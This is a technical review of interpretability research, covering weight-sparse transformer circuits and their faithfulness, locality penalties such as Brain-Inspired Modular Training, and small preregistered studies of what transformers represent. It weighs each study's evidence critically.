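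These results could not have come from counting edges, and they concern the model before pruning. But they do not establish that sparse models work differently from dense ones. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method. If so, the benefit of sparse weights is that they made the method easier to find.

Gao and colleagues looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, along with bridges, which are learned maps between the two models' activations. They changed a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary.

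### The replication

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison using one dense and three sparse two-layer models trained on simple stories, and measured circuit size by the number of nodes. On two tasks that involve matching a pronoun to a name, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given task loss. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark or a period, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

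Drori counted nodes, so these results don't follow from the sparse models having fewer edges. But the models weren't closely matched, since they had different numbers of nonzero weights and the sparse ones were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one. That width gave the search many more nodes to choose from in the sparse models, much as the probes of Herbst and colleagues had more experts than dense layers to choose from.

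Drori then asked whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they work the way the full model does. Earlier researchers had found that masks alone could make networks with random weights do well on vision tasks, so a search for circuits might find ones that the trained model doesn't use. Four results supported this concern.

Drori also tested pruning on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task the model never learned.

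In the original model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct this attention, so in the pruned circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the surviving nodes carried a strong signal only at names. Someone reading the circuit would misunderstand how the original model locates the name.

Some nodes had different roles after pruning. One node responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

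Pruned circuits can behave differently from the original model on new inputs. In one of the pronoun tasks, the model reads a sentence such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" and should continue with "her", to match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it mostly matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the other rule and failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences.

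LayerNorm is part of the cause. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so LayerNorm enlarges whatever remains, as it did in SoLU models. A few nodes that contributed little to the original answer can then determine the answer on their own. When Drori kept LayerNorm's scale the same as in the original model, the circuits grew much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so this doesn't fully fix the problem.

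### What the replication puts in doubt

Drori says explicitly that the results are evidence against the pruning method and little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori's method was also not exactly the same as that of Gao and colleagues. They had set removed nodes to their averages, while Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

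Gao and colleagues also had doubts about faithfulness. A stricter test would replace each removed node's activation with values drawn from other text instead of a constant average. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass. They argued that using averages was more likely to make circuits look too large than too small, because it pushes the model into unfamiliar states. Drori's results show that removing nodes can also give the model abilities it didn't have.

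One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros worked better than averages, because their own team had usually found smaller circuits with averages. They still thought the examples of nodes changing roles were very clear. Another commenter explained how pruning can create a false circuit. Suppose three nodes change the score of an answer by +3, +1 and −4, so that they cancel in the complete model. If pruning removes the third, the other two raise the score by 4. The test of necessity might not catch this, because removing those two nodes from the complete model would lower the score by 4.

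This commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove so that the circuit performs as badly as possible. In the example, the adversary would leave the third node in place and the circuit's effect would vanish. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break real circuits by exploiting noise.

A third commenter asked whether the results were just an instance of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small networks that can learn a task well. The commenter argued that finding a usable screw among many random pieces of metal doesn't mean you can learn nothing about a screw's purpose by examining it. The reply was that the small networks in the hypothesis still have to be trained, whereas masks had worked on random weights without any training. The commenter accepted the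 correction.

Zhang's results suggest that these problems may affect sparse and dense models unequally, which would make them matter more for the comparison. In the vision models, Zhang stopped LayerNorm from enlarging the remaining activations. When LayerNorm was free to enlarge them, the dense model's circuits lost much more of their agreement with the complete model than the sparsest models' circuits did, and pruned models could appear to have smaller circuits. The OpenAI models differ from the vision models in many ways, so we can't say how much of the 16-fold gap this effect explains.

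Zhang also showed that a repaired search can find parts that matter. After removing 70% of the weights without further training, Zhang restored some of the removed weights that were inside the dense model's circuit for a given kind of image. This undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions on images of that kind. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Drori proposed a similar repair for language models, which is to choose a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

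### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each individual weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short piece of code.

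To score a rule, they removed the weight and then restored it only where the rule applied. *Recovery* is the share of the lost performance that this brings back. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the share brought back the *inverse*. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

One weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words "import" and "from". Restoring it only at those words recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none, for a score of about 1. A random rule that covers 30% of the text should recover about 30%, and its inverse about 70%, for a score of 0.3. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable only if a rule covering no more than half of the text scored at least 0.75.

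They tested four models: the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a high average score over ten new samples of text, reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get:

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One new sample | Ten new samples |
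|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test lowered every figure, but the dense models' figures fell by more than half. For Drori's two models, the ratio of the sparse model's share to the dense model's rose from about two to about six. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The newer abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. Changing the language model that writes the rules changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

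The sparse models' advantage on this measure, too, may follow partly from the constraint. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one often has an effect too small to measure reliably. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. The comparison between Drori's models is the most useful because both learned from the same stories, although the match isn't perfect, since the sparse model is wider.

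Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but most of these are zeros, which they count as trivially interpretable. Among the nonzero weights of the OpenAI model, 85% failed the strict test. Some may have failed because the rules were too simple. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when a rule could use only the current token, and +0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

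A neuron's weights can show structure that a label for the whole neuron misses. Judging by its activations, one neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to be monosemantic, detecting verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six responded to verbs of speech, three suppressed the neuron on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven responded to punctuation.

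## Penalizing long connections: does locality produce modules?

Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections in a network, regardless of which neurons they joined. A locality constraint also depends on how far apart the connected neurons are. It is predicted to produce groups of neurons that researchers can see in a diagram and study separately.

### From brains to evolved networks

Wiring in a brain takes up space and uses energy, and long connections delay signals. Neuroscientists have long suggested that pressure to save wiring could make brains modular as a side effect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this prediction in simulated evolution.

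The networks received eight pixels as input and were evolved to detect whether certain patterns were present on both the left and the right side. One set of runs selected networks only for accuracy, while the other also penalized the sum of squared connection lengths. After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of runs with the penalty and in none without it. When the task changed to detecting a pattern on either side, networks evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

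Two further results make this weaker evidence for locality. Modularity also rose when the cost depended only on the number of connections, so sparsity may be enough. It rose too, though less, when the task was to decide whether any four pixels were on, a problem that doesn't divide into parts. A network can therefore become more modular by this score even when its task has no separate parts. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), found that connection costs also produce modules within modules.

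### How Q works, and why short connections raise it

To compute Q, one divides the neurons into groups and adds up, over all groups,

L/m − (D/2m)².

Here m is the number of connections in the network and L is the number inside the group. D counts the connection ends at the group's neurons, so a connection inside the group counts twice. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected after randomly rewiring the network while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. Researchers usually search for the division with the highest Q.

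Take six neurons in two triangles, with one connection joining the triangles. Of the seven connections, three lie inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven connection ends. Therefore

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36.

Without the joining connection, Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

Now arrange 100 neurons in a ring and connect each one only to its two neighbors. Every neuron is in the same situation, so there are no natural boundaries. But if we cut the ring into ten arcs of ten neurons, each arc contains nine connections and 20 connection ends, and

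Q = 10 × [9/100 − (20/200)²] = 0.80.

The ring scores far higher than the triangles because short connections mostly stay within a group, wherever the group boundaries are placed. A length penalty therefore nearly guarantees a high Q, much as a limit on nonzero weights guarantees few edges. Testing whether the groups do separate jobs is more informative than measuring Q.

Some structural modularity also appears without any locality penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used a different measure of clustering to compare trained and pruned networks with 320 random shufflings of their weights. The real networks were often more modular than all 320 shuffled versions, although they were "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

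### Recurrent networks in a box

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) placed the neurons of recurrent networks in three-dimensional space and penalized long connections. The networks became modular, but single neurons responded to several aspects of the task, a property called mixed selectivity.

Some of the same researchers then asked what kind of modularity the penalty produces. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) spaced 100 neurons evenly in a box. They multiplied each weight's penalty by the distance between the two neurons it connects and by their communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between them by any route. The baseline used L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of every weight equally and so encourages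 only sparsity.

They trained 1,000 networks of each kind on a task that involved remembering a location and choosing the option closest to it. They also trained 100 of each kind to recognize spoken digits, using spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do. On both tasks, the spatial networks reached a higher Q than the L1 networks, as we would expect from the ring example.

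Among the spatial networks, those with higher Q had weights with lower Shannon entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. When the weights are expressed as shares that add up to 1, entropy is high if the shares are even and low if a few weights dominate. Four equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have about 0.24 bits. Sheeran and colleagues infer that many arrangements of weights can be modular, and that spatial constraints confine training to a small range of them. The distance penalty seems to be the main cause, because networks with only that penalty had the lowest entropy.

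They call the resulting connections "readily interpretable" given the constraints. One can predict roughly where the strong weights will be, but not what any group of neurons computes. In the networks that remembered locations, the correlation between a connection's strength and its length also weakened during training, from −0.43 halfway through to −0.28 at the end. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026), networks with the geometry of real brains similarly formed a spatial structure first, then lost part of it as they learned the task.

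### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turned the idea into a tool for interpretability. They observed that an ordinary network has no reason to put related neurons side by side. Exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's output nor its L1 penalty. Brain-Inspired Modular Training, or BIMT, makes position matter. It lays out each layer as a row of neurons and minimizes

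prediction loss + λ × (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|).

The first sum runs over the weights w and the second over the biases b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length of a connection is d = A × (horizontal distance) + y, where y is the gap between layers. If A is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty reduces to ordinary L1.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can get stuck with long connections that the network already relies on. So every few hundred steps, BIMT takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each one with the other neurons in its layer. It keeps the swap that most reduces the penalty on connection length, or leaves the neuron in place if no swap reduces it.

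Suppose that two inputs sit at positions 0 and 1, directly below two hidden neurons. The left input connects to the right hidden neuron with weight 3, and the right input connects to the left hidden neuron with weight 2. Let A = 2 and y = 0.5, so a diagonal connection has length 2.5 and a vertical one 0.5:

| | Length of each connection | Cost with BIMT | Cost with A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 2.5 | 2.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 2 = 12.5 | 2.5 |
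| After the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

If both hidden neurons feed one output midway between them, the swap doesn't change the length penalty on those connections. The network still computes the same function, with a fifth of the length penalty. Ordinary L1 penalizes both arrangements equally.

### Modules visible to the eye

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on tasks with known structure. In one, the network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two disconnected parts. In another, three formulas shared the terms x₁², x₂² and x₃². One hidden layer ended up with exactly three active neurons, one for each term, which is the kind of neuron designers of interpretable architectures hope for.

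The method didn't always produce such neurons. A small transformer had to infer a number from one example and apply it to a new input. Several of its neurons correlated with the number, but none determined it alone, and pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

The researchers say performance fell modestly or not at all. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and on three other tasks it stayed at 100%. But on two of the three formula tasks, the loss rose by factors of about eight and eleven, although it remained small in absolute terms.

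The researchers compared training methods on a regression problem to see what locality adds to sparsity. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. Adding either the distance penalty or the swaps made the network easier to read. With both, it had two visible parallel modules and a lower loss than with L1 alone. This supports the design, but the researchers tested only one problem and judged modularity by eye.

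One experiment did disable the modules, in a network trained to add two numbers modulo 59. The network had developed three tree-like parts, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but two correct voters would still win without the third. The network seems instead to combine evidence from all three parts. Because the parts all serve one function, their separation in the diagram isn't functional modularity. The exact layout was also unstable, since changing the starting weights by about one part in a million altered the connections between the later layers.

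In a second study, *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks with 400 neurons in a square grid on 20 simple cognitive tasks. They grouped neurons by the tasks in which their activity varied most, then measured whether neurons of the same group were neighbors. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network was clearly more clustered than the shuffled versions, but the L1 network and the network without regularization were not. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

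This shows that BIMT puts neurons with similar activity near each other. But the L1 network could only pass this test by chance, because neurons' positions don't affect its training. It may contain the same groups, scattered across the grid. One could check by swapping the positions of neurons in the trained L1 network to shorten its connections, which wouldn't change its behavior. If this brought the members of each group together, the benefit of BIMT would come from how it arranges the neurons rather than from what they compute.

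### Do the modules help automated methods?

Liu and colleagues suggested that visible modules could complement other interpretability methods. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this on five networks that classify handwritten digits, each trained with a different method. Nainani searched them for the circuits that detect closed circles and straight lines.

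For circles, he gave the network an image of an 8 and an image of a 3, which differ mainly in whether the loops close. He copied activations from the first run into the second, one neuron at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the output toward that of the 8. The neurons with the largest effect formed the circuit. The table shows how far the circuit's output scores were from those of the original network (lower is better), and the share of possible connections missing from the circle circuit:

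| Training method | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Missing connections, circles | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

BIMT scored best on every measure, but L1 alone accounts for most of the improvement over the unregularized network. L1 achieved 86% of the reduction in the output gap for circles and 99% for lines. On lines, L1 and BIMT differ by 0.05, with 95% intervals of about ±0.3. The locality terms seem to help on circles, but the two circuits classified the digits about equally well, with 97.0% accuracy for BIMT and 96.1% for L1.

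The intervals come from resampling images, not from training new networks, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The output gap also depends on the scale of a network's scores, which a penalty on weights may shrink. BIMT saved at most 2.7% of the search time. Nainani had predicted that the networks would take equally long to classify an image, since they all do the same kind of calculation, but BIMT took 1.7% longer than L1. An unexplained difference of that size makes it hard to attribute a saving of one or two percent to modules.

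Nainani deserves credit for stating hypotheses about BIMT, including one that it would hardly help circuit discovery, and for saying what would falsify them. But the hypotheses appear in the same paper as their tests, and the conditions for falsifying them have no numerical thresholds. One condition, for example, is that the search times are "relatively similar".

### Maps in language models

Liu and colleagues left tests on large language models for future work. The closest tests in transformers come mostly from researchers who want models to resemble the brain, where neighboring neurons often respond to similar things. These researchers usually encourage neighboring units in the model to have similar activity rather than penalize the length of connections.

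*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) arranged a language model's units on a two-dimensional sheet and rewarded nearby units for having similar activity. The units formed clusters that matched meaningful categories of text and resembled the organization of the brain's language system. *TopoNets* (2025) applied a related approach to vision models and to two small language models, including GPT-Neo-125M, and compared the map's smoothness with scores on a grammar test. *Topoformer* (2025) is closer to a wiring constraint, because it restricts attention layers to local connections. A BERT model trained this way developed ordered maps in each layer without a significant loss of performance.

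Such a map could help a researcher find units that handle, say, verbs. But training rewards something close to smoothness, so a smooth map is no more surprising than a high Q after a length penalty. A map can also change gradually, without any boundary between modules. Researchers would have to disable a cluster and test the others to find out whether it has its own function, as Salomone and colleagues did with families of experts.

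### Disabling the modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind for a length penalty in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They trained small networks to control an agent that moves through a grid, either to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles or to reach the correct one of two keys. As in BIMT, they penalized long connections and periodically relocated neurons. They then identified modules with an algorithm rather than by eye, using both the connections and the correlations between neurons' activations.

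The modules corresponded to directions of movement. The researchers disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, then ran 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional grid, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%. In a less strongly regularized network, disabling the two modules cut the corresponding moves by 91% and 42%, so the separation was less complete. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module didn't increase the share of actions that ended in failure, which suggests that the rest of the network still made sensible decisions.

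This is much better evidence of separate functions than a diagram or a Q score. But a module may include the outputs for its own moves, and setting the weights into those outputs to −50 would suppress the moves even if the hidden neurons were not specialized. Disabling only hidden neurons would avoid this problem, though the test would still need a random baseline.

The tasks also divide naturally, since moving left or right depends mainly on horizontal coordinates. A network trained to play the video game Pong, where navigation is simpler, formed one module. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average success fell by 11–13% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

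### When structural modules specialize

In the two-part networks that Béna and Goodman built in 2021, each half specialized in its own digit only when the halves were almost completely separate. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the experiment with 25 neurons in each half and added an ablation measure. They trained a readout to identify a digit from both halves, silenced one half, and recorded the loss of accuracy. Specialization was still weak when Q was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

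They then varied the conditions to find out what else matters:

- **The data.** The halves specialized less when the two digits tended to be the same, because recognizing one then helped to identify the other. They specialized more when their inputs came from different sets of characters.
- **The inputs.** Giving each half its own image encouraged specialization. When both halves saw both images, specialization depended mainly on size, and appeared when a half had too few neurons to recognize both digits.
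- **The timing.** With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. A group of neurons can therefore be specialized at one step and not at the next.

These conditions help explain why Soligo and colleagues found separate functions. Their networks were small and very sparse, and received the coordinates for each direction as separate inputs. Language models are a less favorable case because their layers pass information through a shared hidden state and the subjects of text overlap. A length penalty might still produce specialized modules in a language model, but the grid-world result gives little reason to expect it.

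*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues for making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. It reports that forcing weights into clusters reduces accuracy and fails to give the clusters meaningful roles. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had found little loss of accuracy from encouraging clusters, so the loss may depend on the method, but preserving accuracy doesn't make the clusters specialize. In the 2026 experiments, competition kept accuracy near that of an ordinary network, and the groups' activity became correlated with particular classes of input. Correlation is weaker evidence than ablation, but the result fits with EMO, where changing how the router assigned documents to experts produced groups that worked largely on their own. In both cases, the designers controlled which inputs reached a group rather than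 the length of its connections.

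## Small studies that logged their predictions before running the experiment

Only one experiment described so far, on Command A+, had a pass mark that its researchers called preregistered. Logging predictions in advance is easier in small projects, where one or two people can train a new network in hours. Several such projects did this in 2026. Most were about what networks represent, not whether one architecture is more interpretable than another, but they show what happens to a hypothesis when researchers record its failed predictions.

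### What a transformer keeps in its hidden state

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, represents which pieces are on which squares. In 2026, a researcher posting on an online forum asked when this happens with other kinds of data. The researcher hypothesized that a transformer represents a feature in its hidden state if, and only if, it needs the feature to predict the next token. The "only if" makes the hypothesis easier to disprove, because it predicts that the hidden state will lack features the transformer doesn't need.

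The author trained small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on seven kinds of data: Othello games, Bach's music, routes through cities, aircraft flights, repeated shuffles of eight objects, paths through mazes, and the logs of a web server. Probes then tried to recover features from the hidden state. A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so the study had three baselines:

- **An untrained network.** Its weights are random, but its hidden state still contains some information about the input. The study's main score is the gap between a probe's score on the trained network and its score on the untrained one.
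- **Data shuffled within each sequence.** This keeps the tokens that occur together but destroys their order. A probe that scores 85% on real data and 80% on this data is mostly detecting which tokens are present.
- **Data shuffled across the whole dataset.** This also destroys the information about which tokens occur together.

In the city-route experiment, the probe for a traveler's location on a grid had a gap of more than 0.5 on real routes and only 0.01 on fully shuffled ones, which suggested that the network had built a map. When the author copied the hidden state from one route into another, the model continued as if it were on the first route. But nearly four fifths of this effect was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer, so much of the apparent map was a record of which places occur together.

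### Two failures and a replacement

The author analyzed the first five kinds of data without fixing any predictions in advance, and most of the results seemed to fit the hypothesis. For example, a network doesn't need a note's position in the bar to predict the next pitch, and the gap for that feature was only 0.006.

The first real test used mazes. To choose the next step, the network needs the current cell and the goal, but not the cell where the path began. On May 27, 2026, before generating any mazes, the author committed to a public code repository a prediction that the gap for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 late in the path. Each commit has an identifier computed from its contents, so nobody can edit the file later without changing the identifier. But authors can set a commit's date themselves, so the date is convincing only if the commit was public at the time.

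The author then trained a six-layer network on 100,000 mazes of 8 × 8 cells. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152, so the prediction failed. The author's prediction that the network would represent distance in the maze also failed.

In response, the author kept the idea that usefulness for prediction mostly determines what a network represents, and added a second mechanism called carry-through. Attention copies early inputs forward by default, so they remain in the hidden state whether or not the network needs them. Features that the network would have to compute along the way should still be absent if they are useless. On May 31, before downloading the web logs, the author locked one prediction for each half of this revised hypothesis:

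| Feature | Locked prediction | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of the maze path | Absent (at most 0.10) | 0.152 | Failed |
| Size class of a web session's first request | Present (at least 0.10) | 0.168 | Held |
| Number of large responses so far in the session | Absent (at most 0.10) | 0.291, or 0.220 after a position control | Failed |

The position control was needed because the number of large responses tends to grow as a session goes on, so a probe could predict the count from position alone, and a trained network represents position more sharply than an untrained one. The author probed only at one fixed position and, separately, removed the part of the count predictable from position. The gap stayed above 0.10 both times. The author added this control after seeing the result, but it could only have helped the prediction, so adding it late doesn't weaken the evidence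 that the prediction failed.

### What the locked threshold changed

Without a threshold, an author could easily have explained away the maze result by calling the starting cell "mostly absent". If the probe's score is its accuracy, the probe was wrong about the cell four times out of five, so that description would have been reasonable.

The author had a lot of room to interpret the results when no standard was locked in advance. A gap of 0.089 for the identity of musical chords counted as weak confirmation of the prediction that the network represents them. For the shuffled objects, a gap of 0.053 counted as a small but significant sign that the network represents their current arrangement. By the standard locked for the mazes, both features would have been absent. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because some features have many more possible values than others, but the author didn't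 have to choose any standard in the earlier analysis.

The replacement has less support than the author's tally implies. The author counts two successes in two advance tests of carry-through, apparently including the starting cell of the maze. But the idea came from that result, so the result can't test it. The only advance confirmation left is the gap of 0.168 for the first request. Along with carry-through, the author predicted that useless computed features would be absent. That prediction failed on the same dataset, and the author then narrowed the claim to early inputs only.

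It's also unclear how much the claim is about architecture. If attention copied inputs forward because of how it is built, an untrained transformer would do so too, and subtracting its score from the trained model's would leave no gap. The gap measures something training adds, so "by default" must mean that training tends to produce this copying even where it doesn't help.

The author gave carry-through about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it, and thought it about 40% likely that the claim merely restates the known fact that the hidden state carries information from layer to layer. They didn't expect the findings to transfer to large language models. The evidence that the networks learned their task is weakest for the maze and web-log networks, because the author checked only their prediction error and not whether their next steps were valid. The error reported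 for the web logs is nearly the same for real and shuffled data, which, if correct, suggests that the network learned little from the order of requests.

If carry-through is right, finding a feature by probing a transformer's hidden state would be poor evidence that the network uses that feature.

### A log of 130 predictions

Mishchenko and Gavrilin (2026) kept a much longer log of predictions while developing a new kind of layer in *LawKAN*. They started from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a function on each connection and add up the results at each node. In LawKAN, the node instead combines its inputs by a known mathematical rule, such as the rule for performing one rotation after another. In that example, the network learns only the individual rotations and, optionally, a small correction for where real hardware departs from the rule.

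They wrote down a prediction before each experiment and later published the verdicts:

| Round | Met | Right direction only | Refuted | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiments | 40 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Later tests | 16 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Revision | 22 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Final fixes | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 14 | 29 | 4 |

The other four were withdrawn, inconclusive or never triggered. An entry also counts as met if the experiment ended in a fallback outcome listed in the entry beforehand, so 83 is a generous count.

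Some entries concern the network's internal structure. In the rotation task, each connection can use nine fixed functions of two angles, but the exact solution needs only three. Networks restricted to those three had an average error of 2.75 degrees, slightly better than the 2.79 degrees of networks with all nine. Networks with the same number of weights but randomly chosen functions had an error of 32.9 degrees, so the choice of functions mattered far more than their number. The trained weights also came close to the values in the exact solution, so a reader can interpret them as half the angle of each rotation.

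In another structural study, Mishchenko and Gavrilin changed the task so that the solution needed a function the connection didn't have, and varied how strongly the task depended on it. They predicted that making this dependence four times as strong would multiply the error by 4.0, give or take 0.5. The measured ratio was 4.10. They also predicted that adding the missing functions would keep the error below 0.3 degrees at every strength, but it reached 0.497 degrees, so they recorded a partial refutation.

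The researchers had already proved that a connection without the necessary functions leaves an error that no training can remove, so these successes mainly show that the code works. The outcomes of the predictions about the learned correction were harder to know in advance. On a real robot arm, the researchers hid parts of the correction's input and found that the correction depends on both of the movements being combined. In further tests, they found that gravity was not the main reason the arm departed from the rule, but they couldn't determine whether play in the joints was.

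Other entries concern only performance, such as whether LawKAN has a lower error than ordinary networks or standard calibration methods. A good result on these shows that the built-in rule helps, but not that it makes the network easier to understand. One early positive result, on a Kinova robot arm, disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The published summary sorts entries by round and verdict, not by subject, so its totals don't show whether structural predictions did better than predictions about performance.

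The log is also weaker evidence than a public commit. Mishchenko and Gavrilin published the predictions and verdicts, which they call "an authorial record", but the dated journal is available only to editors and reviewers on request. Other readers have to trust them about the dates and whether any entries are missing. *Blind directions of physical learning networks* (2026) describes its criteria as "pre-specified rather than registered" because no third party had time-stamped them. It also reports missing one of its two criteria and discarding a first run because of a programming error.

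### Bars that could not fail

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical bars for claiming to understand a network. The network was a transformer with two layers and 104,448 parameters, trained on strings of nested brackets to track how deep the nesting is and whether the string is valid. Each bar compares the trained network with a specification of how it is supposed to work. McCann first applied them to the network from which the specification was built, then to four more networks trained from different seeds:

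| What the bar compares | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence, which is zero if they match) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019 |
| Weights, after the best alignment (squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's activation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
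| Predicted and measured losses from ablating one component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

The original network seems to pass three of the four criteria, but as McCann says, these passes are trivial. The plan was to write the specification by hand as a program. McCann instead used the trained network with labels on its parts, so the weight comparison compared the network with itself.

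The plan for the last two bars was to predict each component's effect from its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change. On the original network, these predictions had a correlation of −0.22 with the measured effects. McCann replaced them with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along the path between two activations. This change had a good technical reason, since gradients are small and noisy at the end of training. But the sum along the path equals the effect being measured, apart from rounding, so the new predictor couldn't fail.

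Only the comparison of outputs was a real test, and the original network missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74. It missed even though McCann had dropped a planned penalty on the weights because it would have made the threshold unreachable. The paper describes dropping the penalty as its one deviation from the plan, although it also reports changing the predictor, the specification and the number of test samples. McCann deserves credit for leaving the threshold unchanged and counting the result as a miss.

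The specification failed on the other four networks. Three of them passed the output bar, but the specification predicted their internal workings poorly. McCann's explanation is that separately trained transformers compute the same function in hidden states rotated relative to one another. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two networks, the autoencoder explained 97–99% of the variance. Across nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, the figure was 85–99%.

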